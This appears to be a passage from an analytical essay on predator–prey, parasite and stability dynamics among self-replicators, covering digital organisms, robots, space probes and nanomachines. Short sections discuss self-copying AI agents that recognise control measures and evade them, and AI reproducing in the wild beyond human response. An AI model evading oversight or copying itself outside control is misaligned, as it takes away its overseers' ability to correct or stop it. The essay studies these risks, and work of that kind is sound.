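In Kephart's account, a flu strain can start an epidemic if each infected person infects 1.1 others on average, but it eventually dies out if each infects only 0.9. Defences can therefore succeed without stopping every copy, as long as each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average.

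Suppose control has reduced a replicator to R successors per copy, with R below 1, and N copies remain. They will produce N·R/(1 − R) more copies before the last one is gone. If a fraction u of new copies can evade the control, the expected number of evaders is:

u·N·R/(1 − R)

With R = 0.9, 1,000 copies will produce about 9,000 more. If one copy in a million can evade the control, the chance that any evader appears is a little under 1%. If one in a thousand can, about nine are likely to appear. Stronger control that reduces R to 0.5 leaves only about 1,000 more copies, and so a ninth as many chances for an evader to appear.

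The eradication of smallpox is the best-known success of this kind. Health workers vaccinated the contacts of each known case, and the disease disappeared even though they did not prevent every infection. Smallpox is also the only human disease ever eradicated, and Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites this to show how hard it is to eliminate evolving nuisances.

Evidence from engineered microbes is also mixed. The best containment circuit tested in a laboratory lets about one cell in a hundred billion escape, according to *From domination to partnership*, so a large enough release would include some escapees. But in the few large field releases, the engineered bacteria declined rapidly or merged into the local community. An escaped replicator still has to compete with whatever is already there.

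For AI systems, much depends on u. An exact copy of a model's weights is no better at evasion than the original, but if agents rewrite their own code or prompts, u could be much higher than it is for random mutations. Müller and colleagues expect evolvable AI to improve itself by design and to pass on what it has learned. Agents that could recognise a control measure might work out a way round it, so the control itself would raise u.

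Boudry, a philosopher who disputes much of the case that AI is close to dangerous evolution, agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would probably be very hard to eliminate, because attempts to destroy them would favour those that were hardest to destroy. But he argues that defenders adapt too. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades, and neither side has won permanently. He expects security experts to develop better ways to track down self-replicating AI systems, with the help of well-behaved AI.

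Kephart's predictions offer some support for this. In the 1990s he thought virus writers and defenders were roughly evenly matched, but warned that the existing defences would fail within a few years as viruses multiplied. He proposed automating the defence, which is the kind of adaptation Boudry has in mind.

The comparison has a weakness because people write most computer viruses as well as the defences against them, so both sides have worked at roughly human speed. In Avida, replayed parasites that could not respond to their hosts died out far more often than those that could. Defenders who adapted more slowly than the replicators would face a similar risk, unless their defences were broad enough to cover new variants.

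Boudry's argument therefore depends on how fast defenders can adapt, and he thinks it would fail only if an AI improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that the possible losses are too great to wait and find out. AI systems that hunt other AI systems might respond fast enough. But if they also copied themselves onto other people's computers, they would cause those people the same problems that Welchia did.

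## Robots and other physical machines

A machine that can take a robot apart can gain charged batteries, motors and refined metal. How much it benefits depends on how hard the robot is to dismantle and how many of the parts it can use. In a simulation, by contrast, a program that kills another can feed on it only if the simulator lets energy pass between them.

A computer can copy a program in seconds, but copying a robot requires gathering materials, making many kinds of parts and assembling them. Robots already help to build robots in factories, but no robot makes its own chips, motors and batteries from raw materials. Researchers have therefore studied predation among self-replicating machines only in equations, though they have tested hunting and growth in real machines.

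### Robots that hunted without feeding

In the late 1990s, Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved controllers for a pair of small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view. The prey could move twice as fast, up to 16 centimetres a second, but its infrared sensors detected objects only three or four centimetres away. The robots met in a walled square 47 centimetres wide. If the predator touched the prey within 50 seconds, it scored 1 and the prey 0; otherwise the scores were reversed.

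Each controller was a small neural network, with its connection strengths written as a string of bits. The researchers ran populations of 100 predators and 100 prey for 100 generations. They tested every individual against the best opponents of the previous ten generations, then made five copies of each of the 20 highest scorers, flipping a few bits in each copy. They did most of this in simulation. When they repeated the basic experiment on real robots, performance was much the same. Some of the simulated strategies never appeared, because they were too fragile for noisy sensors and motors.

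The predators and prey cycled through the same strategies instead of improving steadily. Predators alternated between chasing the prey and staying in one area to strike when it came close. Prey alternated between keeping still near a wall and racing around the arena. Chasing works against prey that keep still, but racing prey outrun a chaser. A predator that waits can catch racing prey, but it never reaches prey that keep still. Each switch by one side therefore made it worthwhile for the other to switch, and after four switches both were back where they had started. In the best run, prey began racing in generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and started again in generations 58 and 98.

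Core War's evolved warriors fell into similar cycles, and drawing opponents from all earlier generations helped in both cases. The robots' strategies lasted longer and became more general. Giving the prey a wide-angle camera also reduced the cycling, because prey that could see a predator coming could refine their escape instead of switching to a different one. With that camera, robots trained only against recent opponents tended to beat those trained against the whole history.

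Nolfi and Floreano doubted that cycling was always a failure. In three of their four set-ups, they could take any champion, hold it fixed, and quickly evolve an opponent that defeated it. If no strategy beats all the others, a population may do best by staying able to switch strategies.

The experiment is good evidence about pursuit, but it did not test predation. A catch earned the predator a point but no energy or parts. Each population was fixed at 100, so the predators could not die of starvation or wipe out the prey. Long chases also carried no penalty, although a real robot predator would have to recover the charge it used.

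### Robots that take in parts

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that grow by adding parts. They call this a metabolism only if a robot grows by its own abilities, with no help except from robots made of the same components, and takes in nothing but energy and robot parts.

The Truss Link is a motorised bar used as a building block for larger robots. It is 28 centimetres long and can extend to 43. A magnet at each end lets it join other links at a wide range of angles. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six loose links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, and the triangle then attached itself to the star. The combined structure crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster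 down a gentle slope.

Some structures that broke apart in a fall also reassembled. In another test, a tetrahedron dropped a link that was simulating failure and replaced it with one it had found. The links are programmed to let go when their batteries run low, so a robot does not have to carry a dead part.

An operator at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting prepared sequences of movements. The researchers built the course, with its ledge and obstacle, to make the folding possible, and they adjusted it repeatedly over 37 attempts. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

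Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat structure that precedes the tetrahedron formed in 44.3% of the runs, but no run produced a tetrahedron. They argue that one would have formed with more time, and so that links could grow even by moving at random. That may be true, but the simulation cannot show how long it would take, because no tetrahedron formed.

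The links were also ready-made, and each cost more than $200 in materials. Each had its own motors and batteries, so a robot that absorbed one gained both parts and stored energy. But the robots took in only loose links and structures that the operator had steered into place, and none of these resisted. The experiments showed that a robot's body can be useful as material, but not that one robot can overpower another and gain more than it uses up.

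One demonstration came close to reproduction. A tetrahedron on a raised platform reached down through a slot with its walking stick and lifted the point where a triangle and a star were joined. The loose ends below then connected to form a second tetrahedron. The researchers tried various set-ups over 61 trials, and the final set-up succeeded in three of ten attempts. The new tetrahedron inherited nothing from its helper, because its shape came from the operator and its links were like all the others. Robots of this kind could evolve only if they passed on instructions for their own assembly, as von Neumann's automaton does.

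Wyder and colleagues compare their modules to amino acids, the roughly 20 molecules that living things use to build proteins. The comparison suggests that standard parts, which make robots easier to repair, would also make them better prey. Animals can build their bodies from other animals because digestion breaks prey down into the same small set of molecules that the predator is made of. Similarly, a robot made of standard modules could reuse the modules of another like it, but would get only scrap and perhaps some charge from a robot with unusual parts.

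Other robots get energy from organic matter. Researchers in Bristol built small machines called EcoBots that carry microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest food such as dead flies and release electrons. The cells give so little power that the robots have to store charge between short movements. The robots get energy from their food but no new parts, so they can feed themselves but cannot grow.

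### Space probes that prey on each other

Fermi's paradox has led astronomers to work out what might happen if machines could build complete copies of themselves. One civilisation that launched a self-copying probe could fill the galaxy with probes in perhaps ten million years, yet nobody has seen any. One proposed explanation is that copying errors eventually turn some probes into predators, which reduce the number of other probes. Predation would benefit a probe because other probes are probably the easiest source of the materials it needs.

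Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this explanation on a simulated network of 500 stars. Each star had its own Lotka–Volterra equations, with an added limit on how many prey its resources could support. Probes travelled to neighbouring stars at a rate that fell with distance. Predators ate only prey, and raw materials never ran out. Forgan started both kinds of probe at one star and did not simulate the mutation itself.

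In the basic case, the populations rose and fell before settling. If travel between stars is ignored, Forgan's equations imply that each star ends up with about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, although its resources could support 20,000 prey. Predation keeps the prey population 95% below that limit, but about half a million prey remain across the network. When growth rates, resources or travel rates differed between stars, the totals kept oscillating, but large numbers of prey survived. Forgan concluded that predation does not reduce the number of probes enough to explain why nobody has seen one.

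These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how fast a probe would copy itself or hunt. The equations also allow a population to shrink to a fraction of one probe and then recover, so they cannot show whether a star would lose all its probes.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) makes an earlier argument that does not depend on these rates. The original probes spread outwards from their home star in all directions. Predators appear later, at one place, and must also stop to copy themselves, so the region they occupy stays smaller than the region their prey have reached. In a finite galaxy, however, the prey eventually run out of new space, and the predators could then catch up.

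Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected to Forgan's assumption that predators live only on prey. A fox cannot eat grass, but a probe that has started to eat other probes would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They therefore changed the equations to:

dx/dt = α·x − β·x·y − B·x

dy/dt = δ·x·y − γ·y + A·y + B·x

x is the number of original probes and y the number of predators. The terms with α, β, δ and γ are the Lotka–Volterra terms for prey births, kills, predator births and predator deaths. The new term, A·y, is predator growth from raw materials. B is the small rate at which original probes mutate into predators.

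If A is greater than γ, predators multiply even where there is nothing to hunt. With the values Chen and colleagues chose, the originals decline once y exceeds (α − B)/β, which is about 2. The predators keep multiplying, so the originals go extinct. The predators then fill the galaxy about as fast as the originals would have, so predation reduces the number of probes even less than Forgan found.

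The result depends on the predators being able to use both sources of food with little penalty. A machine equipped for both mining and hunting might copy itself more slowly than one that only mines, and if that made A smaller than γ, the predators would need prey again. The original probes in the model also never evolve defences. Still, the objection to Forgan is sound. A robot that strips others for parts need not give up its other supplies, so scarcity might not protect the last prey.

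### Limits on runaway nanomachines

The smallest imagined replicators would copy themselves fastest. In *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that popularised nanotechnology, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that self-copying machines of molecular size could spread like pollen and consume the living world. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. No such machine exists, and some researchers, including the chemist Richard Smalley, have doubted that one is possible.

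*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates that a minimal replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed them down, the descendants of one such machine could convert all life on Earth into more replicators in about two hours.

The replicators would have to eat living things because few other materials supply both carbon and energy, and ordinary rock has too little of either. Vegetation on land holds about ten times as much energy per square metre as strong sunlight delivers in eight hours. Living matter is short of some elements, however, and contains so little sulphur that replicators built to the designs of the time might need up to 41 times as long to copy themselves. Replicators drifting on the wind from one release point would need weeks to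 spread around the world, though someone could release them in many places at once.

Freitas thought waste heat was a tighter limit. Assume that building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules, and that the final doubling of the population releases as much heat as building 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, the mass of all living things. That is 5 × 10²³ joules. At an average temperature of 27°C, the Earth in Freitas's model radiates about 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun. The final doubling then takes:

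5 × 10²³ / (5.2 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 10⁷ seconds

The final doubling would take nearly four months. Each earlier doubling slowed by the heat limit takes half as long as the next, so all the heat-limited doublings together would take about seven months. If the replicators warmed the planet by only 4°C, the final doubling alone would take about 20 months. Freitas concluded that monitoring could detect the replicators in time for people to respond.

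In the mailing-list message *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) objected that the 100 megajoules is an estimate for machines whose designers did not try to save energy. Plants use 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would fall to about three weeks, and by the same formula, they would fall to less than six hours at the 0.1 megajoules that Drexler considered possible in theory.

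Finney also found the 20-month case absurd, because people would notice the loss of New York well before the climate changed. This objection seems right, and it means detection is easier than defence. The time limits are useful only if somebody has a defence ready.

### Active shields

Drexler proposed an "active shield" of nanomachines that would patrol the environment and attack dangerous replicators of all kinds, as white blood cells attack germs. Rival teams would develop shields and threats against each other in sealed laboratories, then test the best shields in space. Drexler argued that defence can work because cells and bodies have held off replicating invaders for a billion years, helped by prepared positions and plentiful resources.

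Drexler conceded that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The danger would therefore come first, and people would have to contain replicators until shields were ready. He suggested giving replicators counters that limit the number of copies and making them depend on a substance found only in the laboratory. He also thought designers could keep replicators from evolving by storing several copies of the instructions and repairing any errors.

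Error correction is a sound precaution, but it doesn't stop a person from redesigning the replicator. Drexler expected theft and abuse of replicators to be a greater problem than accidental escape.

Freitas estimated that a shield inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year, for 100 seconds each, would need about 10²¹ microscopic robots. Together they would have a volume of only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. Freitas preferred defenders that factories would make in advance and that do not copy themselves. Such defenders could not spread out of control as the Welchia worm did. They would also have an advantage because breaking a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one.

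Finney replied that a shield able to enter every cell safely would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable. If so, replicators could destroy the world long before it existed. Freitas assumed that the attackers were less efficient than green plants.

Even a working shield might be dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Joy, quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), called one "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Whoever controlled the shield would have machines inside every living thing. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* accepts that it would need extreme surveillance and that a single controller could turn it against everyone. It proposes dividing a shield into parts that watch each other and can together overpower any part that goes wrong. This would guard against one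 corrupt controller, but every part would still need access to living things, and separate parts could share the same design fault.

Later work made the original danger look less likely to arise by accident. Freitas and Merkle quote a 2004 paper in which Drexler says that factories using nanomachines need no free-living replicators. They also cite the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which said that such a replicator would have to move, protect itself, carry its own plans, digest random chemicals and manufacture parts, all in one tiny package. Someone would have to put these abilities together on purpose. Drexler considered other nanotechnology weapons a more pressing problem because they would be easier to build and more attractive to fund.

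### Which relations carry over to bodies

Competition applies to physical machines too, because those that need the same metal or charging points reduce each other's supplies. A robot could also be a parasite by getting its own plans into another machine's factory. A factory can work on only so many things at a time, so the parasite would take production time from the owner, as parasites do in Stringmol.

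Predation probably carries over best to physical machines, since a body is valuable whatever the rules of the world. But if predators and prey have the same mass and the predators get all their material from prey, each kill can supply enough material for at most one new predator, and less if any parts are damaged. This limits the conversion efficiency e in the Lotka–Volterra equations to at most 1. The limit does not apply to predators that can also use raw materials, like those in the model by Chen and colleagues.

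Slow copying also slows changes to physical defences. A robot cannot quickly add armour or replace its parts with ones that an attacker cannot use, but its owner can change its software overnight. Exploiters can also attack faster through software. A worm that spread through networked robots would control their bodies without building or dismantling any, and could do so long before robots can make their own motors.

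## Food chains and population stability

In a food chain, each organism eats the one before it, as foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass. The positions in the chain are called trophic levels. Plants form the first level because they get their energy from sunlight, plant-eaters form the second, and the predators that eat the plant-eaters form the third. Real food chains usually overlap, since foxes also eat birds and berries. Dunne's *Food Webs* defines a food web as the network of feeding relations among the species in a habitat.

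A digital community could also have levels, if some programs collected resources and others lived on what those programs had collected. The number of levels depends on what passes between them and how much is lost in each transfer.

### The energy in a digital food chain

Ray treated processor time as the energy of Tierra. Adami compared processor time in Avida to the carbon source that feeds bacteria in a dish, except that digital organisms have no substitute for it. But processor time cannot be stored, so a program that kills another can take over only the time its victim would have received later, not the processing its victim has already done.

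Computers run on electricity but turn nearly all of it into heat, so one program leaves no energy for another to use. Money is a closer equivalent to the energy stored in a body. One AI agent could hold money, another could take it, and either could spend it on processor time. Agents that earned money from people would form the first level of the food chain, and agents that lived by taking money from those agents would form the second.

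Each level of a food chain gets less energy than the one below it, because animals burn most of what they eat to stay alive and never catch all their prey. Ecologists often assume that about a tenth of the energy at one level reaches the next.

Here is an invented example with somewhat smaller losses. The first level has 100,000 units of energy a day. Each level captures 20% of the energy of the level below and can use 80% of what it captures, so it ends up with 16%:

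100,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16,000

16,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 2,560

2,560 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 410

If an agent needs 100 units a day to keep running, the fourth level can support four agents, and one accident could wipe them out. A fifth level would get about 66 units, which is too little for a single agent.

Software food chains can waste less energy between levels than biological ones. In the Avida experiments where parasites took 80% of their hosts' processor time, none was lost in the transfer. If every level took 80% from the one below in this way, a first level with 100,000 units would supply the next three with 80,000, 64,000 and 51,200. But each level would leave its victims only a fifth of their energy, and if they could not reproduce on that, the chain would collapse from the bottom.

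### Did Tierra have a food chain?

Tierra's hosts, parasites and hyper-parasites resemble three trophic levels, but they would form a food chain only if each level lived on energy from the one below and all three persisted together.

The parasites used their hosts' code but took none of their energy. The hyper-parasites took energy from the parasites, but could live without the parasites and drove them extinct. Tierra therefore had a series of strategies, each effective against the programs common at the time. The cheaters that came later added one more feeding link, but nothing fed on them either.

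According to Ray, about a dozen size classes coexisted more or less persistently within the first 100 million instructions of a run. Diversity was greatest at mutation rates of one per eight or sixteen generations, and the smaller size classes were mostly parasites. Despite this diversity, every organism drew processor time directly from the simulator.

Avida's parasites form a second level of the food chain, because they get all their processor time from their hosts. Avida's predators are also one level above the prey that gather food from the grid.

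### Living on waste, trade and combat

Programs can also depend on what others leave behind. In *Evolution of Resource Competition between Mutually Dependent Digital Organisms* (2004), Johnson and Wilke gave digital organisms two depletable resources, each of which produced the other as a by-product when consumed. Two types evolved, each consuming the resource that the other produced.

With mutation turned off, the numbers of the two types oscillated, sometimes in large, regular swings and sometimes in irregular swings of varying size. The two types depended on each other, but this did not stabilize their populations.

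Adami had earlier proposed a ring of three resources, where one logic operation turned A into B, another turned B into C, and a third turned C back into A. Adami expected either that a self-sufficient organism would perform all three operations or that colonies of specialists would form where the supplies of the three resources met. Removing one species at a time would then show whether the community could recover.

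Neither ring has a top or a bottom, so neither has trophic levels. Energy cannot circulate like this among living things, because each user turns some of it into heat, but a simulator can supply new processor time at every step. In nature, feeding on waste starts from an outside supply. *Urdar*, another digital ecology, is modelled on populations of *E. coli* bacteria living on a single sugar, where one strain breaks the sugar down only partly, leaving food for others.

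The computer scientist John Holland designed Echo, a simulation in which agents can trade, mate and fight. Each agent's genome is a string of letters, and the letters are also the world's resources. An agent reproduces when it has collected enough letters to copy its genome. As Hraber, Jones and Forrest (1997) explain in *The Ecology of Echo*, the winner of a fight gets all the letters in the loser's stores and genome. An agent attacks only if its hidden rule matches a tag on the other agent. This allows A to attack B and B to attack C without A attacking C, as in a food chain.

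Holland built a small ecology by hand to illustrate these rules. Flies attacked caterpillars, ants attacked flies, and caterpillars traded honeydew to the ants. Smith and Bedau (2000), in *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, looked for similar structures in thousands of runs that began with random genomes.

A much simpler system evolved. Agents with nearly identical genomes all traded the same resource, and a genome containing more of that resource would eventually replace the others. Occasionally a mutation led to fighting. In one run of 100,000 generations, combat broke out around generation 43,600 and lasted about 600 generations. The population crashed, and none of the most common fighting genomes survived for more than 20 generations. Agents trading a different resource then took over. A run with twice the mutation rate had seven such outbreaks.

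The most common fighters could all attack one another, so they did not form food-chain levels either. The worlds may have been too small for a food chain, since one population that Smith and Bedau analysed had only about 65 agents. Hraber and colleagues had found that an earlier version of Echo resembled nature in how common its species were and in how the number of species rose with area, but a community can show both patterns without having a food chain.

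Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes PolyWorld, a simulation in which organisms with small neural networks move around a flat landscape where food grows. Each organism has two stores of energy. Eating fills both, and every action, including neural activity, drains both. An attack drains only the victim's health energy. When that reaches zero, the victim dies and becomes a piece of food containing the energy left in its other store. A killer can therefore gain energy by eating its victim, as long as the carcass contains more energy than the hunt used. Killers can also eat the food that grows, so they do not belong to a single trophic level.

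Such mixed diets may be the normal outcome. *Food webs and the principle of evolutionary adaptation* (2021) adjusts the Lotka–Volterra equations over time to raise measures such as the community's average fitness. Whenever new feeding links could appear, a food chain turned into a more complicated web. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) describes Foodchain, a model whose organisms only try to eat a random neighbour at each step. It can be used to study how predators and prey make each other more complex, but it has no plants or other food supply, so it can't be used to study how many levels a given supply can support.

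### Persistence, balance and cycles

Whether a chain or web lasts is a separate question from how it arose. If mutation stops, so that the types are fixed and only their numbers change, "stable" can mean several things.

A community persists if no type dies out, however much the numbers vary. Tierra's programs of lengths 79 and 82 persisted although their numbers varied chaotically. A community returns to balance if its numbers recover after a disturbance, as happened with the six species that Chow and colleagues studied in Avida. Numbers can also repeat in a steady cycle, as they did for Tierra's programs of lengths 79 and 80.

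*Stability of Ecological Systems* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023) gives stricter, mathematical definitions. A balance is stable if a community that starts near it stays near it. It is asymptotically stable if the community also returns to it, and marginally stable if the community stays near without returning.

The balance in the Lotka–Volterra equations is marginally stable. In the earlier example, the populations balanced at 500 prey and 100 predators. If an accident then killed half the prey, their number would swing between 250 and about 880 for ever. The equations never change the value of this quantity:

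V = e·a·N − m·ln N + a·P − r·ln P

As the prey population N and the predator population P change, the prey's part of V rises exactly as fast as the predators' part falls, and vice versa, so V stays constant. Because V is lowest at the balance point, a community that has moved away from that point cannot return to it on its own. Each new disturbance moves the community to a different cycle. After many random disturbances, it is likely to reach a cycle in which one population falls so close to zero that it dies out.

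Small changes to the equations remove these neutral cycles. If the prey have limited resources, their growth slows as they become crowded, and the populations spiral back to balance. Forgan's model of space probes included such a limit, which is probably why the populations settled in its basic case.

### The paradox of enrichment

In a standard predator–prey model, giving the prey more food can make the community less stable. The ecologist Michael Rosenzweig named this the paradox of enrichment in 1971.

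The model makes two changes to the Lotka–Volterra equations:

dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K) − c·N·P/(B + N)

dP/dt = e·c·N·P/(B + N) − m·P

K is the carrying capacity, the number of prey that the resources can support without predators. Predators also now need time to deal with each victim, so there is a limit, c, to how fast one predator can kill. B is the number of prey at which it kills at half that rate. The predators hold steady when the number of prey is:

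N* = m·B/(e·c − m)

The community returns to this balance only if K < B + 2N*.

When the prey rise slightly above N*, each predator is already busy and kills a smaller share of them than before, so the prey increase further. Crowding slows their growth, but it does so less when K is larger, and when K is above the limit, crowding is too weak to stop the increase. The predators eventually multiply, reduce the prey to well below N* and then starve, and the cycle starts again.

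With r = 1, c = 10, B = 500, e = 0.1 and m = 0.5, N* is 500 and the limit on K is 500 + 2 × 500 = 1,500. If K = 1,000, the community settles at 500 prey and 50 predators. If K = 2,000, it would balance at 500 prey and 75 predators, but any disturbance sends it into a permanent cycle. Unlike the neutral cycles of Lotka–Volterra, this cycle reaches the same size wherever the populations start. Raising K further makes the swings larger and brings the low points closer to zero, where a chance event could kill the last few animals.

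The paradox depends on predators being able to reach all the prey. Hiding places and interference between predators both make the population swings smaller. Wagner and colleagues protected Avida's prey in a similar way by making attacks fail when prey were scarce.

### May's bound

Ecologists once generally believed that large, complex communities were more stable than simple ones. In 1972, Robert May challenged this with a calculation about communities with random links between species.

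Imagine S types at a balance. Left alone, each would return to its usual number at a rate of 1. Each possible effect of one type on another exists with probability C, the connectance. Its strength is a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of σ. For large S, the balance is almost certainly stable if:

σ√(SC) < 1

A large system of S types with random interactions is almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than 1, where C is the fraction of possible interactions that occur and σ is their typical strength relative to the rate at which each type recovers by itself. Each type is affected by about S × C others. Some push its numbers up and others push them down, so their effects partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only as the square root of how many there are. Once that strength exceeds the recovery rate, some small disturbance will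 grow.

With 100 types, a connectance of 0.1 and a strength of 0.3, the left side is 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, so the community is stable. With 120 types, it is 0.3 × √12 ≈ 1.04, so the community is unstable. The limit is 111 types, but it would be 444 if the links were half as strong.

Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, refined the bound by accounting for the kinds of links in a community. In a predator–prey link, an increase in prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the prey and partly cancel the original disturbance. Competition and mutualism instead amplify disturbances. In competition, an increase in one type reduces its rival, which helps the first type increase further. In mutualism, each partner's increase helps the other increase.

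Predator–prey links multiply the left side of May's bound by 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, while an equal mixture of competition and mutualism multiplies it by about 1.64. The community of 120 types would therefore be stable with predator–prey links, at 0.38, and unstable with the mixture, at 1.70. Even the community of 100 types would be unstable with the mixture. But predator–prey communities swing more as they recover, because the links that stop a disturbance from growing also make populations overshoot.

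Allesina and Tang checked their formulas by simulation. The table gives results for a connectance of 0.25, a strength of 0.5 and types that recover by themselves at a rate of 2.

| Links between types | Most types at which at least half of the communities were stable |
|---|---|
| Mutualism | 18 |
| Mixture of competition and mutualism | 41 |
| Competition | 50 |
| Random | 109 |
| Predator–prey, in two models of natural food webs | 295 and 649 |
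| Predator–prey, arranged at random | 745 |

Allesina and Tang were surprised to find that predator–prey communities with the arrangements found in nature were less stable than random ones. A larger share of weak links also made them less stable. Different kinds of links may have different effects when combined. Fortuna and colleagues cite models in which a mixture of antagonistic and mutualistic links stabilises a community, and losing either kind can destabilise it.

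May's bound applies only to small disturbances and assumes that a balance exists. A community that violates the bound will leave its balance, but it may then enter a cycle in which every type persists. The bound also assumes that every type can recover by itself, which may be optimistic. Chen, Wang and Liu cite work showing that observed food webs are stable only if most of their species strongly limit their own growth.

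### What more computing power would do

Ecologists made these models for animals and plants, so applying them to programs that gain more computing power is inference.

More computing power would probably add few trophic levels and would mostly support larger populations at the existing ones. In the invented example, each level gets 16% of the energy of the level below it, so adding a level as large as the current top level would take 6.25 times as much computing power.

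If self-copying programs had predators, extra processor time and memory could make their populations less steady by raising the prey's carrying capacity. In the example of the paradox of enrichment, doubling the capacity from 1,000 to 2,000 made a steady community cycle. Competing programs could also stop coexisting, as Avida's species did once resources were no longer scarce.

Under May's bound, faster processors alone would not change whether a community is stable. If everything happened twice as fast, the links between types would be twice as strong, but each type would also recover twice as fast. The community would become less stable only if the extra power let more types live together, linked more of them or strengthened the links relative to how fast each type recovers.

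However, people would not speed up along with the programs. If an operator takes a day to notice that one type is spreading and reduce its processor time, programs that run twice as fast will do twice as much in that day. In the models that Chen, Wang and Liu review, longer delays between a change and its effects generally make a community less stable, and adding a delay never stabilises an unstable one.

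An operator could instead give each type a fixed quota of processor time. Each type would then limit its own growth, which is the condition that observed food webs seem to need. But a quota would work only while the operator could tell which programs belonged to which type, and a program that changed as it copied itself might soon count as several types.

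## Stability when the members evolve

Evolutionary stability is the ability of a community to persist when new mutants, including exploiters, keep arising. A community whose numbers recover from every disturbance can still lack it, because a mutant may grow faster than any earlier type. For example, an operator can keep the existing types of program in balance by giving each a fixed quota of processor time, but has no quota ready for a type that does not exist yet.

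In Kovács and colleagues' model of chemical strands, a new strand spreads if its growth rate when rare is higher than the dilution rate. Its arrival nearly always raises the dilution rate, and existing strands that can no longer grow fast enough to match it die out.

Suppose the dilution rate is 1.0 and three residents grow at 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 when rare. A newcomer that grows exponentially at a rate of 1.4 raises the dilution rate to 1.4. The residents at 1.1 and 1.3 disappear, although they had coexisted in balance and the newcomer is slower than the third resident.

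These newcomers only compete. A parasite can do more damage, because it may eliminate the types it needs for its own reproduction.

### How parasites empty a well-mixed world

Suppose that programs copy each other, as they do in Stringmol, and that anyone may meet anyone. Copiers copy other copivers and also parasites, which have lost the copying code:

dR/dt = a·R·R − φ·R

dP/dt = q·a·R·P − φ·P

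R is the number of copiers and P the number of parasites. Each copier meets and copies any given copier at rate a, and any given parasite at rate q·a. Each individual dies at rate φ. The growth rate per head is then a·R − φ for copiers and q·a·R − φ for parasites.

If q is greater than 1, the parasites grow faster per head than the copiers, however many parasites there are. The ratio of parasites to copiers rises at a rate of (q − 1)·a·R, which stays positive until the last copier is gone. The parasites then die out too, since nothing is left to copy them.

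Tierra's hosts avoided this outcome because each could copy itself on its own. Copiers that need a partner can't recover this way, because they meet less often as they become rarer.

### Maynard Smith's objection

Theorists met this problem in the 1970s, while studying the origin of life. Copying errors limit how long a molecule can be and still pass on its sequence, so early molecules were probably too short to hold much information. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed that several short ones could hold more by forming a ring, which they called a hypercycle. Each member copies itself and also helps the next member to copy itself. The growth per head of member i is:

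a_i + b_i·X_(i−1) − φ

Here a_i is the unaided copying rate of member i, X_(i−1) is the number of copies of the previous member, and b_i measures how much help member i gets from each of those copies. Members of a hypercycle coexist well if they don't evolve. In the standard model, rings of up to four members return to balance, and longer ones settle into a steady cycle.

In 1979, the biologist John Maynard Smith objected that selection does not reward a member for helping. The formula includes the help a member receives but not the help it gives. A mutant that gets 10% more help from the previous member therefore displaces the normal type even if it gives nothing to the next member, in which case the ring breaks.

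Spirov describes a related mutant that helps a member further along the ring and so bypasses the members in between. Either kind of mutant can destroy the hypercycle and leave a single replicator.

### Koonin's argument

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argued that any simple system of replicators is vulnerable to parasites. Their replicator contains instructions for making copying machinery and a tag that the machinery uses to recognise what to copy. If the tag is shorter than the whole sequence, a mutant can lose some of the instructions but keep the tag. The machinery still copies the mutant, and does so faster because it is shorter.

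Sol Spiegelman's experiments in the 1960s show how far such shrinking can go. He moved RNA from a virus through a series of test tubes, each supplied with the enzyme that copies it. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 218.

A replicator could protect itself completely if the tag covered its entire sequence, since any mutant with a missing part would then go unrecognised. But Koonin and colleagues argue that a parasite-free state cannot last, because checking the whole sequence takes more resources than checking part of it. While there are no parasites, the extra checking brings no benefit, so replicators with a laxer check take over and parasites can arise again.

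Their model adds a limit on resources and a defence:

dR/dt = R²·(1 − (R + P/q)/K) / (1 + α·D) − e·R

dP/dt = q·R·P·(1 − (R + P/q)/K) / (1 + D) − e·P

K is the carrying capacity and e the death rate, which I take to be equal for both types.

 D is the strength of the defence, and α is its cost to the copiers relative to its effect on parasites.

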